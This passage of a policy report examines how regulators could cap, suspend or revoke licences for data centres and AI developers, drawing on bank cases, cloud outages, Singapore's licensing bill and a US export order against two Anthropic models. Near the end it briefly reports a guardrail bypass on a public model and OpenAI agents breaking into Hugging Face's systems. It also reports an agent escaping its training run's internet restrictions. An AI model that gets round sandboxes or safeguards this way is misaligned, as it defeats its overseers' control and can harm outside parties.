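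The cap also affected which business the bank kept. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* describes how the bank pushed out $15 billion of deposits from other financial institutions within weeks. A bank that cannot grow has a reason to hold riskier assets that earn more. *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo* reports an early sign of this in 2018, when the bank's risk-weighted assets, which count riskier loans more heavily, rose from 64.6 to 65.8 per cent of total assets while other large banks became less risky. The change was small, and over the full seven years Wells Fargo's ratio lagged behind its rivals'.

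The incentive would be stronger at a data centre. A company limited to a fixed number of chips would replace old ones with faster ones and reserve them for its most valuable work, which might be the training runs that worry the regulator. A cap on total computing speed would prevent the company from adding speed through upgrades, but not from reserving its chips for that work.

Nobody has isolated the cap's effect on compliance. Wells Fargo was also under many other orders, and no similar bank committed the same offences without being capped. *Warren Pushes Fed to Reject Wells Fargo’s Effort to Lift Growth Restriction* (2024), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, points to a new enforcement action by the bank's licensing agency more than six years after the cap began. The following year, the Federal Reserve decided that the bank had met every condition for lifting the cap. These can both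 be true because the conditions covered governance and risk management, not everything the bank did.

### Why nobody can estimate the chance of revocation

Revocations of large licences are too rare to study with any of these methods. None of the six banks in the earlier table lost its licence, but if regulators revoked licences in 39 per cent of such cases, six cases in a row without a revocation would still happen about 5 per cent of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the six cases therefore rule out only a revocation rate above 39 per cent. The banks were also chosen for being famous, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation implies.

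In the earlier example of a $40 billion data centre, revocation deterred more than a growth cap if companies thought its chance was above 4.5 per cent. Showing that the true chance was lower would take about 65 proven violations in a row without a revocation, all comparable and decided by regulators who behaved the same way. If regulators proved two serious violations a year at the largest sites, that would take more than 30 years. Companies will have to guess the chance long before then, probably from the first one or two cases.

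## What happens when a large data centre stops

A regulator deciding whether to close a data centre needs to estimate the collateral harm, C, to customers who broke no rule. Software faults, cooling failures, a fire and drones have stopped large sites since 2023, providing some evidence of what customers lose and how quickly they recover. Most of these stoppages came without warning and ended within a day or so, whereas a revocation could come with months of notice and would be permanent.

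| Place and date | Cause | How long it lasted | What stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris, April 2023 | Water leak, then a fire | About a day for most services, much longer in the damaged zone | Google Cloud services in the region |
| Singapore, October 2023 | Cooling fault | Almost 14 hours | Payments, cash machines and online banking at two banks |
| Northern Virginia, October 2025 | Software fault | About 14.5 hours | New servers, a major database, and apps that relied on them |
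| UAE and Bahrain, from March 2026 | Drone strikes | Not restored by September 2026 | Banking, payment and delivery apps |

### A software fault in Northern Virginia

Late on 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, lost access to one of its main databases in Northern Virginia. Programs find the database through the domain name system, which works like an address book for computers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two copies of the software that updates the address book were running at once. One had fallen behind and overwrote a new list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list, which left the database with no address.

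AWS repaired the address book in under three hours, but customers could not reliably start new servers until the next afternoon. The system that manages the physical servers had lost contact with them. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, it fell so far behind that it made no progress, and engineers had no established procedure for fixing this. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, puts the disruption at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services.

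Servers that were already running kept working, so the disruption was much milder than a closure would be. But for about an hour and a half, some users of Amazon's data warehouse in every region of the world could not run queries, because the software checked their identities in Virginia. AWS calls this a defect. A regulator planning to close a major site would have to find such dependencies beforehand, and the operator may not know about all of them.

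### Backups that did not work in Singapore, Paris and London

On 14 October 2023, the cooling system failed at a Singapore data centre run by Equinix, which rents space to other companies. Computers belonging to DBS, the country's largest bank, and to Citibank overheated and shut down. Mothership (2023) reported a minister's statement that 810,000 login attempts and about 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions failed. Fintech News Singapore's *810,000 Failed Logins, 2.5M Transactions Affected by DBS and Citi’s Service Disruption* (2023) reports that the disruption lasted from 2.54 pm to 4.47 am the next day.

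DBS and Citibank both switched to backup data centres. Singapore's regulator allows a bank's critical systems no more than four hours of downtime in any 12 months, and FinTech Futures' *MAS orders DBS Bank and Citibank to investigate banking services disruption* reports that neither bank recovered in time. DBS had set up part of its network wrongly, and Citibank had connection problems. DBS had already suffered several failures that year, and the regulator barred it from new business ventures for six months.

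In April 2023, cooling water leaked into a battery room and started a fire in a Paris building where Google rented space. Google divides each cloud region into *availability zones*, groups of data centres that should be able to fail separately, but customers lost services across the region for a time.

Google had a similar problem in London in October 2026. One of its zones lost mains power, and the backup generators did not start because their control system misread a voltage signal, according to *Google Cloud* (2026), an article in the German trade magazine Speicherguide. Work moved to neighbouring zones and overloaded them, which prolonged the disruption. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the outage disrupted Lloyds' banking app, court video links and delivery services in Britain, and Revolut's card payments across Europe.

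If a region has three equal zones and one stops, the other two must each take on 50% more work. They can do this only if they were running at no more than two-thirds of capacity, and cloud companies that are short of equipment have good reason to run them closer to full.

### Six months without the Gulf regions

The closest thing to a sudden permanent closure happened in the Gulf in early March 2026. Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* reports that two of AWS's three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired and the third was strained by extra traffic. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers,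 and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans could not cope with losing two zones at once, and that customers were responsible for keeping backups elsewhere.

Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing company, switched to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reported that within days the food delivery app Talabat and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay were also working again, but Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact centre were still down. EnterpriseAM had to move its own website to another region and restore missing articles by hand from its office computers.

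In April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates' zones. By then most customers in both regions had moved, as Markovic reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

Some customers recovered overnight, and most within six months. AWS has not published how many customers it means by "most" or how many lost data, and it has an interest in making the recovery look good. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said that customers unable to move their operations "would have been down for months and months", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes*.

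The Gulf regions were also easier to replace than most. AWS sent their customers to the United States, Europe and Asia, where it has much more capacity. The Gulf could not absorb Northern Virginia's customers if that region closed. But the strikes were worse than a revocation would be in one respect, because a regulator can let the storage keep running while customers collect their data.

### What a day of lost service costs

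CyberCube, which models insurance losses, estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million for the Northern Virginia failure. In November 2026 a server fault cut off Microsoft's email and other office software in many countries for most of a day. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, put the insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

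These estimates leave out losses at uninsured companies and harm that isn't financial. During the Microsoft failure, some British police forces could not receive crime reports online, and a pharmacists' association warned of delayed prescriptions.

A survey by New Relic, a software monitoring company, puts the average cost of a high-impact outage at $1.85 million an hour for each business (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). Multiplying that by 1,000 businesses and 14.5 hours gives about $27 billion, 46 times the top of CyberCube's range. But the survey average covers only outages that businesses considered serious, and many customers of a cloud region lose much less because they catch up the next day. A reasonable guess for one bad day at a very large region is between several hundred million and a few billion dollars.

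### What notice would save

The cost of a closure cannot be found by multiplying the one-day cost by the number of days, because customers gradually move elsewhere. Suppose a region's customers lose $50 million for each day without service and would spend $500 million on moving. If the regulator closes the region without warning and customers move at a steady rate over the next 100 days, they go without service for 50 days on average. With six months' notice, perhaps 95 per cent will have left before the closing date, and the rest will take another 100 days to move.

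| Event | Lost service | Cost of moving | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-day outage | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| Closure without warning | $2.5 billion | $500 million | $3 billion |
| Closure after six months' notice | $125 million | $500 million | $625 million |

On these invented figures, giving notice removes almost four-fifths of the harm. Notice is therefore an inexpensive way to make the threat of revocation more believable, and a licence could set the migration period in advance. The drawback is that the site keeps operating during that period. If the violation is a dangerous training run, the regulator would have to stop the run at once and let the other services close slowly.

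The calculation also assumes that customers can move their work elsewhere. If a fifth of the region's work could not be moved for a year, the loss would increase by $3.65 billion. Even long notice would reduce this extra loss only if somebody used the time to build more capacity.

### What would have to move from a cloud region

A cloud customer has to move its data, its programs, and the settings that control who may use them. It also has to redirect its users and its connections with other companies, and test the result. Moving the data alone can take months. Copying an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) over a link that carries a trillion bits a second takes 93 days, though ten such links would take just over nine. At an illustrative charge of 2 cents per gigabyte, the transfer would cost $20 million, which is little for all the customers in a region. The staff time for testing and repairs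 would probably cost far more.

Amazon's experience suggests that planned moves are slow. Its multiyear Region Flex programme aims to spread its shopping business over more AWS regions, partly because power is short around Dublin. Cloud Computing News (2026), citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports plans to move some work to Frankfurt and Zaragoza, at a higher running cost. Amazon says some of the details are wrong or out of date. Amazon could probably move faster in an emergency, but it has allowed years for the programme even though it knows its cloud better than any customer does.

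Moving to a different cloud company is harder still, because the customer has to rewrite programs that rely on the old provider's tools. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers change provider in a year. The difficulty of switching matters if the regulator revokes a licence covering all of a company's sites, because customers could not move to another of its regions.

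### Whether there is room elsewhere

Spare capacity is scarce in 2026. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were using the new capacity almost as fast as it arrived, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Microsoft relies partly on smaller cloud companies for capacity, and its finance chief said some of that capacity was arriving late, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), a news report from Taiwan.

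Buildings and power are also in short supply. Amazon said in October 2025 that it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in a year. At that rate, replacing a one-gigawatt site would take about three months of its construction, and customers are already waiting for most of the new space. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches the power they request, which makes it hard to replace a Dublin site within the country.

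Cloud companies have one reserve, the capacity they use themselves. After the Gulf strikes, AWS told its teams in an internal memo to shrink their own services to the minimum so that customers could migrate, Kantrowitz (2026) reported. The headline service Newsquawk relayed an unconfirmed report from The Information that AWS had also told its engineers to use fewer processors and AI chips to leave enough for customers. A regulator could ask other licensees to do the same during a closure, but they would want payment, and some would be giving up their own AI research to help a competitor's customers.

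### If a training campus stops

Developers save their progress regularly during a training run, so they usually lose only hours of work if it stops suddenly. They can copy the saved model to another site and continue there if they have enough chips. Closing a campus therefore delays a project but does not necessarily end it. Users are not affected as long as the developer's finished models run somewhere else.

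Operators do not normally publish how much of a site trains models and how much serves users, so the split is hard to establish from outside, but estimates exist for whole companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Some $2 billion of that paid for running models for users. Most of the rest paid for research and experiments, and much less for the final training runs of released models. The share serving users has probably grown since. IT Masters Mag reports that Google's models were processing almost 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute for software developers in late 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

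Operators can also change the split between serving users and training within hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, wrote in 2025 that it used its machines to serve users during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night. At the busiest times, 278 eight-chip machines served users, against an average of about 227. Its cluster was tiny compared with a gigawatt campus, but large operators can use the same method. A hall built only for serving is harder to switch to training, because it may lack the fast connections that a big training run needs.

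Much of modern training consists of a model producing answers that software then grades. On the chips, this looks a lot like serving customers, so an inspector would have to check where the answers went to tell the two apart.

If a campus does serve users, moving the model is easy, since a five-terabyte file takes a little over an hour to copy on a ten-gigabit connection. The shortage is in chips to run it on. Suppose a campus had 500,000 chips, and Amazon used every chip it installed to replace the ones that served users.

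| Share of chips serving users | Chips to replace | Amazon's installations needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50,000 | 8 days |
| 40% | 200,000 | 32 days |
| 100% | 500,000 | 81 days |

Amazon has promised its new chips to others, so the wait would be longer in practice. But unlike a bank's cloud provider, the developer can offer a smaller model, limit how much each user gets, or stop research at its other sites and use those chips for customers. If it takes the last option, users lose little and the closure mostly reduces the developer's research, which is what the regulator wanted to restrain.

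Users can also lose a model while every data centre keeps running, as the 18-day withdrawal of two Anthropic models in 2026 showed.

### Which sites a country depends on

The usual figures for dependence measure spending. In the third quarter of 2026 AWS had 26 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to the Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together they had 61 per cent of a $167.7 billion market. About a third of that market was for AI.

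A cloud company's market share shows little about how much any one of its sites matters. A company with a quarter of the market might spread its customers so well that no single closure would matter, or it might have overlooked that its identity checks depend on one site in Virginia. The UK Treasury reported a slightly more useful figure, that more than 65 per cent of British financial firms were using the same four cloud providers in 2020. But it doesn't show whether a bank used them for payments or only for less important work, such as a staff newsletter.

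A better test is what would stop the day after closure and how long it would take to find a substitute. The outages give rough answers.

| Kind of site | Who loses service | Substitute | Does a national service depend on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A major provider's largest cloud region | Businesses and public bodies nationwide, and some abroad | None with enough free room in 2026 | Yes |
| A smaller cloud region | Local banks, shops and agencies | Other regions, within months, if the law lets the data leave | Yes, until customers have moved |
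| A shared building that hosts banks | The banks' customers | A backup site, if it works | Yes |
| A campus that trains and serves models | Users of those models | Other AI sites, if chips are free | Possibly, depending on who uses the models |
| A campus that only trains | Nobody outside the developer | None needed | No |

The Singapore building probably cost a small fraction of what a gigawatt AI campus does, yet its failure stopped millions of payments. The earlier theory that collateral harm grows with the size of the site seems right for comparing two cloud regions, but it fails for comparing a cloud region with a training campus. A $40 billion campus that only trains models may be easier to close than a bank's data hall worth a hundredth as much.

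Lenders to the campus could still lose billions, but unlike a hospital that relies on a cloud region, they can price the risk in advance.

The table describes what a site does on a particular day, so a regulator that relied on the last row would need an up-to-date record of which services run at each site. That record would have to be made before any violation was discovered.

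## What governments have done to data centres and AI companies

On 7 October 2026, Singapore's parliament passed a law that makes it an offence to run a large data centre without a licence and lets a regulator revoke licences. All the MPs supported it, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The law is expected to take effect in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Upgrade or retire?*, so no operator has lost a licence under it yet. Other governments have already used older powers against AI companies and data centres. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its AI models for 18 days.

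### Who needs a licence in Singapore

The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), which the government introduced on 8 September, creates two licences. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) will issue both.

The operator of any data centre that can supply at least 3 megawatts to its computing equipment needs a *data centre licence*, which mainly concerns energy and water. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* compares 3 megawatts to the demand of a major suburban shopping mall. A separate licence covers security and reliability. Data centres of at least 10 megawatts that serve outside customers need it, as do cloud companies that earn an average of at least S$100 million (about US$78 million) a year from users in Singapore. Holders must protect their service against attack, reduce the chance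 of interruptions, plan how to restore it and report serious failures.

Singapore has about 70 data centres, and about two-thirds of them will need the security licence. Together the 70 have just over 1.6 gigawatts of capacity, an average of about 23 megawatts each. Their total is about one and a half times the capacity of the largest AI site in Epoch AI's November ranking.

The licences concern outages, cyberattacks and energy use, and do not limit what anyone may train. A developer that built a campus in Singapore purely to train its own models would need only the data centre licence, because the security licence does not cover a site that only its operator uses. If it also served customers from the campus, it would probably need both licences.

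ControlAI's plan leaves open whether a company needs one licence for all its sites. In Singapore, a data centre licence covers one site and is held by whoever has the most authority over how it operates. The cloud version of the security licence covers a service, even if some of the machines are abroad. IMDA could therefore close one site without affecting the operator's others, but revoking a cloud company's security licence would affect every site from which it serves Singapore.

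The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) told companies that operators who rent out space would not be responsible for customers' equipment outside their control, according to its *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). That is fair when the operator's duty is to keep the power on. Under a law on dangerous AI training, the same rule would let an operator host a tenant's banned training run without breaking its own licence, so the tenant would need a licence too.

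### From a written direction to revocation

| Measure | When it is available | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written direction, for example to carry out an audit or correct a fault | To enforce the duties or run the licensing system | Penalty of up to S$100,000 for disobeying |
| Financial penalty | The licensee breaks a duty or condition and keeps operating | S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher |
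| Censure, a shorter licence or new conditions | IMDA finds no cause grave enough for suspension | None stated |
| Cut in the power the site may use | The same, but only under a data centre licence | None stated |
| Suspension | A sufficiently grave cause, such as a breach, fraud or harm to the public interest | One year |
| Revocation | The same | Permanent |
| Emergency measures | A threat to the continuous provision of a major service seriously endangers the country | Up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$50,000 for refusing |

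This looks like the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation*, but the penalties do not increase steadily. A company that disobeys a written direction faces a penalty of at most S$100,000, while the breach that led to the direction could cost it 10 per cent of its turnover. In practice, the company would usually be guilty of both, so IMDA could impose the larger penalty, and the direction itself adds little pressure.

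The cut in permitted power is the most interesting step for AI. Every data centre licence must state how much power the site may supply to its computing equipment, and IMDA can reduce that limit. Unlike the caps on Wells Fargo and Boeing, this would affect capacity the company already uses. But IMDA may use this and the other lesser measures only if it considers the violation not grave enough for suspension or revocation. To reduce a site's power after a serious breach, it would have to treat the breach as less grave; otherwise it would have to suspend the whole licence.

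The Bill contains a different kind of sanction for operators that promise to limit their use of electricity from a particular source. If an operator breaks the promise, IMDA can make it hand over carbon credits for the extra emissions and pay back the money it saved, minus what it spent on the credits. An operator that saved S$20 million by using cheap gas power and spent S$5 million on credits would owe S$15 million. This removes the gain from cheating, G in the earlier formula, without interrupting anyone's service. The gain can be calculated because electricity has a price, but a company's gain from a secret training run would be harder to calculate.

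### How quickly IMDA could act

IMDA must notify a licensee before suspending or revoking its licence. For the next 14 days, it may not act without giving the company a chance to reply. The order then takes effect no earlier than 14 days after IMDA serves it. The process would take at least two weeks if IMDA heard the company immediately, and four if it waited out both periods.

This is reasonable for a neglected cooling system, but a training run could finish in that time. However, IMDA can change a data centre licence condition immediately after an event serious enough to affect the integrity of the site's operation. That wording fits sabotage better than a training run that is going as the operator planned.

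A company that loses its licence can ask IMDA to reconsider within 14 days, and then has 30 days to appeal to the minister, whose decision is final. The original order normally stays in force during the appeal. But the minister is a politician, whose voters may include people whose banking apps have stopped working.

Delay helps the company when its licence is due to expire. If the company applies for renewal early enough, the old licence continues until IMDA decides. Officials unwilling to revoke a licence could therefore leave the renewal undecided. Victoria used the opposite approach, automatic expiry, against Crown Melbourne.

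Companies can win scarce capacity by promising jobs, research or investment, and IMDA can write these promises into their licences. If IMDA suspects a company has broken one, it must consider the opinion of the Economic Development Board, the agency that attracts investors to Singapore.

### Closing a service in order to protect it

MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* says that officials set the thresholds for Singapore's security licence to cover services whose loss would probably disrupt a large number of businesses. In the terms of the earlier theory, every licence holder therefore has a high C, the harm that closure would do to others. Tan Kiat How, the minister who took the Bill through parliament, warned that a failure at one data centre or cloud company could spread quickly through the economy. He put the digital economy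 at S$144.1 billion in 2025, or 19.3 per cent of national output, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026).

If IMDA revoked a company's licence because of poor backup systems, it would cause the kind of interruption the licence was meant to prevent. Suppose neglect raises the yearly chance of a one-day outage from 2 per cent to 12 per cent, so that customers lose an extra tenth of a day of service per year on average. In the earlier example of a cloud region that closed without warning, customers lost 50 days on average. On these invented figures, closure would reduce downtime only if the neglect would otherwise have lasted more than 500 years. With six months' notice, customers would lose 2.5 days on average, so the neglect would still have to last more than 25 years.

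The comparison would change if the company risked losing its customers' data for good, or if closing one provider frightened the others into fixing their systems. It would also change for a violation unrelated to reliability, such as a dangerous training run, which might do far more harm than an outage. But revocation is hard to justify for the violations that Singapore's security licence covers.

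The law could reduce this harm by preparing for closure, but it does so only for companies that leave voluntarily. A company that wants to give up its licence must give six months' notice and get IMDA's consent, which may come with conditions. When IMDA revokes a licence, it must give at least 14 days' notice. It could choose a later date and give customers the same six months, but nothing in the Bill requires it to. Licensees must plan how to restore their own service after an interruption, but they do not have to plan how customers would move if the company closed.

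The Bill also does not provide for an appointed operator. IMDA can approve the transfer of a licence to another company, but only if the current licensee joins the application. A company that would otherwise lose its licence may well agree to sell. Others would probably want the space, since Singapore received more than 20 applications in its latest competition for new capacity and gave 200 megawatts to four operators in August 2026. A company like PG&E did not have a comparable number of potential buyers.

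The emergency clause lets the minister order any person or organisation to do what is needed to keep a major service running. The minister could perhaps use it to make someone run a service after the original company had lost its licence, though the clause's examples involve gathering information and investigating computers. It would be easier to exempt the company from the licensing rules, with conditions, until its customers had left. That would protect the customers but leave the company that broke the rules in charge of their service.

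The minister could not use the emergency clause to stop a dangerous training run, because the clause applies only when the danger comes from a threat to the continuity of the service. A site may be working perfectly during a forbidden run.

### The fine for carrying on without a licence

Under clause 7 of the Bill as introduced, a company that provides a major service without a licence faces a fine of up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each day it continues after conviction. Clause 23 sets the same fines for running a data centre without a licence.

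Suppose a cloud company earns S$2 billion a year in Singapore. If it breaks a condition of its licence, IMDA can make it pay up to S$200 million. If IMDA instead revokes the licence and the company keeps operating, a court could fine it S$100,000, plus a daily fine that would apply only after conviction and add up to S$3.65 million in the first year. The total of S$3.75 million is less than 2 per cent of the maximum penalty for a breach by a licensee.

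Revocation may therefore cost a company much less than the value of its business if only the fine deters it from continuing to operate. Other pressures would probably deter it too. A criminal conviction would damage a company that sells reliability, banks would struggle to justify to their own regulator why they still used an illegal service, and the company might need Singapore's permission for its other businesses. But those pressures would come from outside the Act, and they would be weakest on a training campus with no customers. A law aimed at such a campus would need a way to cut off the power or seize the chips, or a fine large enough to make continued operation unprofitable.

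The small fine may be aimed at companies that forget to apply. Existing operators have six months to apply after the law takes effect, and they can keep operating until IMDA decides on their applications.

### The old buildings in Singapore

The first real test may be the limit that the government will set on *power usage effectiveness*, the total power a site uses divided by the power that reaches its computers. A perfect score is 1. The sites that won new capacity in August 2026 had to reach 1.25. Singtel, the national telecoms company, says one of its older sites scores about 1.4. For every 100 megawatts of computing, that site would need 140 megawatts from the grid, compared with 125 for a new one.

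The Business Times gives two estimates, 87 and 90 per cent, for the share of Singapore's data centre capacity built before stricter efficiency rules arrived in 2022. Analysts there say that some of these buildings could be too expensive to upgrade. If IMDA set the limit at 1.25 for every site and refused a licence to those that missed it, it might close much of the country's capacity at once.

MDDI has not suggested anything like that. It told companies that continued availability was a priority and that they would have time to adapt. Tan said that owners could upgrade, rebuild or, where commercially appropriate, retire their sites over time. Singtel already plans to retire one of its sites within a few years, but says it decided this before the law. Several MPs worried that even this milder approach might send investment to neighbouring countries by raising costs. Tan replied that Singapore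 competes on reliability and does not need to host every megawatt.

A gradual deadline makes sense for energy efficiency, because a site that wastes electricity for another three years does limited harm. But it also shows operators early on how IMDA treats a rule that many of them cannot meet. If IMDA postpones the deadline each time it approaches, licensees will have good reason to doubt that it will impose the more severe sanctions.

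### Europe's indirect powers

The European Union supervises the cloud companies that serve its banks under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Supervisors have named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies and fine any that refuse to provide information or access. The fine is up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with sales of $100 billion a year, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months.

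Supervisors can recommend changes to the service but not require them, and the company may decline if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The regulators must consider whether this would endanger the banks' operations and give the banks time to leave. The order leaves the data centre open to its other customers. Singapore's law would be stronger if it included a similar exit period.

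Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. That is also ControlAI's threshold for a training licence, but the Commission issues no licences and cannot close a data centre under the Act.

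### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American officials took two AI models out of service in June 2026 without any such law. They used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most advanced that Anthropic had released. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic had at first offered it only to partners who would use it to protect important programs. Fable is the same kind of model with extra guardrails for the public. Gold reports in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, told the government it had found a way around the guardrails, which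 would have given Fable's users something close to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, used either model. The company disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. It presumably had little choice, because a company that sells access over the internet can't easily check every user's nationality.

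The department eased the order on 26 June by allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos to organisations the government had approved. The more dangerous model came back before Fable, the safer one, because officials could vet Mythos's small group of users. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models in return for commitments from Anthropic, which said it would start restoring access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had spent the previous two weeks working with the company to analyse and approve Fable.

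The order against Anthropic resembles the ban on ZTE, since in both cases the same department used the same body of law and relented after the company accepted new terms. But ZTE had broken a settlement, whereas officials gave a safety reason for the order against Anthropic and did not accuse the company of breaking a rule. The order is therefore closer to the suspensions in the draft treaty, which need no violation, than to a punishment. It is good evidence that a government will interrupt a leading developer's business when it sees a danger, but weaker evidence that it would do so to punish past conduct.

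The episode also showed how much companies have to guess about such interventions. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners, and no order requiring this has been made public. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Neither company could consult a scale of penalties or a published test for getting its model back.

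### Why a model was easier to stop than a building

Customers lose much less when a model disappears than when a cloud region does. Their files stay where they are and their other programs keep running. They can switch to an older model or a competitor's, though software built around one model may need changes and some work may suffer. The Anthropic order came from the US government. The US would have borne much of the harm from closing a large American data centre, but its government could accept the smaller harm of losing a model.

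The developer and its lenders also lose less when a government stops a model instead of closing a data centre. The chips that ran Fable could run Anthropic's other models, so the order against Fable did not leave billions of dollars of equipment idle. No landlord lost rent, and no lender had to sell chips in a hurry. Closing the buildings would have stopped every model running there, including other companies' models.

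A model is also easy to bring back. Anthropic expected to begin restoring access within a day of the decision, whereas a closed data centre might lose its customers for good. A regulator can act on weaker evidence when a mistake is easy to correct. Staff at the US nuclear regulator who hesitated over Davis-Besse had to weigh an uncertain danger against weeks of lost electricity. Officials who suspect that a model's guardrails have failed can disable it while they investigate, then restore it.

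Finally, the government did not have to send anyone to a site or seize equipment, because Anthropic ran the service itself and could carry out the order from its own offices. Such an order works only while the developer controls its model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once the developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, and an order to the developer won't stop them.

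The same features limit what such an order can achieve. Eighteen days of lost sales from two models might matter little to a company that had gained months on its competitors by breaking the rules. The order also left the models intact. It may have slowed the company's research, because foreign employees could not use the models, but it did not prohibit training new ones. A regulator that wanted to stop a forbidden training run would still need control over the chips.

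### Existing sites and new ones

Governments have been more willing to delay new data centres than to switch off working ones. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) started its Colossus site in 2024 with gas turbines that had no air-pollution permits, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment kept in one place for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in spring 2025. That July, the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them, and the data centre kept running.

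The company had an argument that it needed no permit, so the case is not a clean test of whether officials would punish a clear violation. But the turbines were large and easy to see, and neighbours were breathing the exhaust. If officials let a site keep running in those conditions, they may find it even harder to close one over a training run that nobody outside can see.

Officials have taken stronger action against planned data centres than against operating ones. Texas paused data centre approvals in August and September 2026, and New York imposed a moratorium. Thailand froze approvals for new projects in 2026 while it prepared national standards. Singapore stopped new developments for three years before it reopened applications in 2022, but its existing sites kept operating.

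Refusing a project cuts off no customers and puts no staff out of work, and lenders may not have paid out any money yet. The company can often invest elsewhere. In the earlier theory, this means C is small, and the regulator only has to withhold permission.

Thailand's government admitted that it could not halt 49 data centre sites already under construction. Nobody yet depended on those sites for computing power, but their owners had permissions and had begun spending. Harm to customers is therefore only part of the reason it is difficult to stop a data centre. Investors who have relied on a permission also have a claim on the government, whether or not the machines are running. A regulator that wants to attach strict conditions to a gigawatt site would do best to set them before construction begins.

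A multi-year moratorium on new data centres also makes it harder to revoke the licences of companies already operating, because existing capacity becomes scarcer and the customers of a closed site have fewer places to go. Scarcity in Singapore has the same effect, although it gives the government a queue of companies that might take over a closed site.

A United States rule of 19 November 2026 gave certain existing data centres in other countries 90 days to get an American licence. If the 90 days began that day, they would end on 17 February 2027. The rule exempted companies headquartered in the United States from some of its requirements.

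The American government can regulate these foreign data centres because its export controls can follow American chips after a sale. It has little to lose if a foreign site fails to get a licence, since most of the local harm would fall on another country. New York had a similar advantage when it threatened Standard Chartered. The exemption reduces the loss at home further by protecting American companies that operate abroad. The rule puts the least pressure on American companies, which own most of the largest sites. A foreign operator might also escape some of the rules by transferring a site to an American company.

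### Pauses that OpenAI chose

OpenAI paused parts of its own work in 2026, which is some evidence that AI companies can survive a suspension, although those facing one are likely to say they cannot. In July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of that type until 28 August.

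OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It promised to resume training only when confident it had added enough safeguards. Reuters later relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model over safety concerns.

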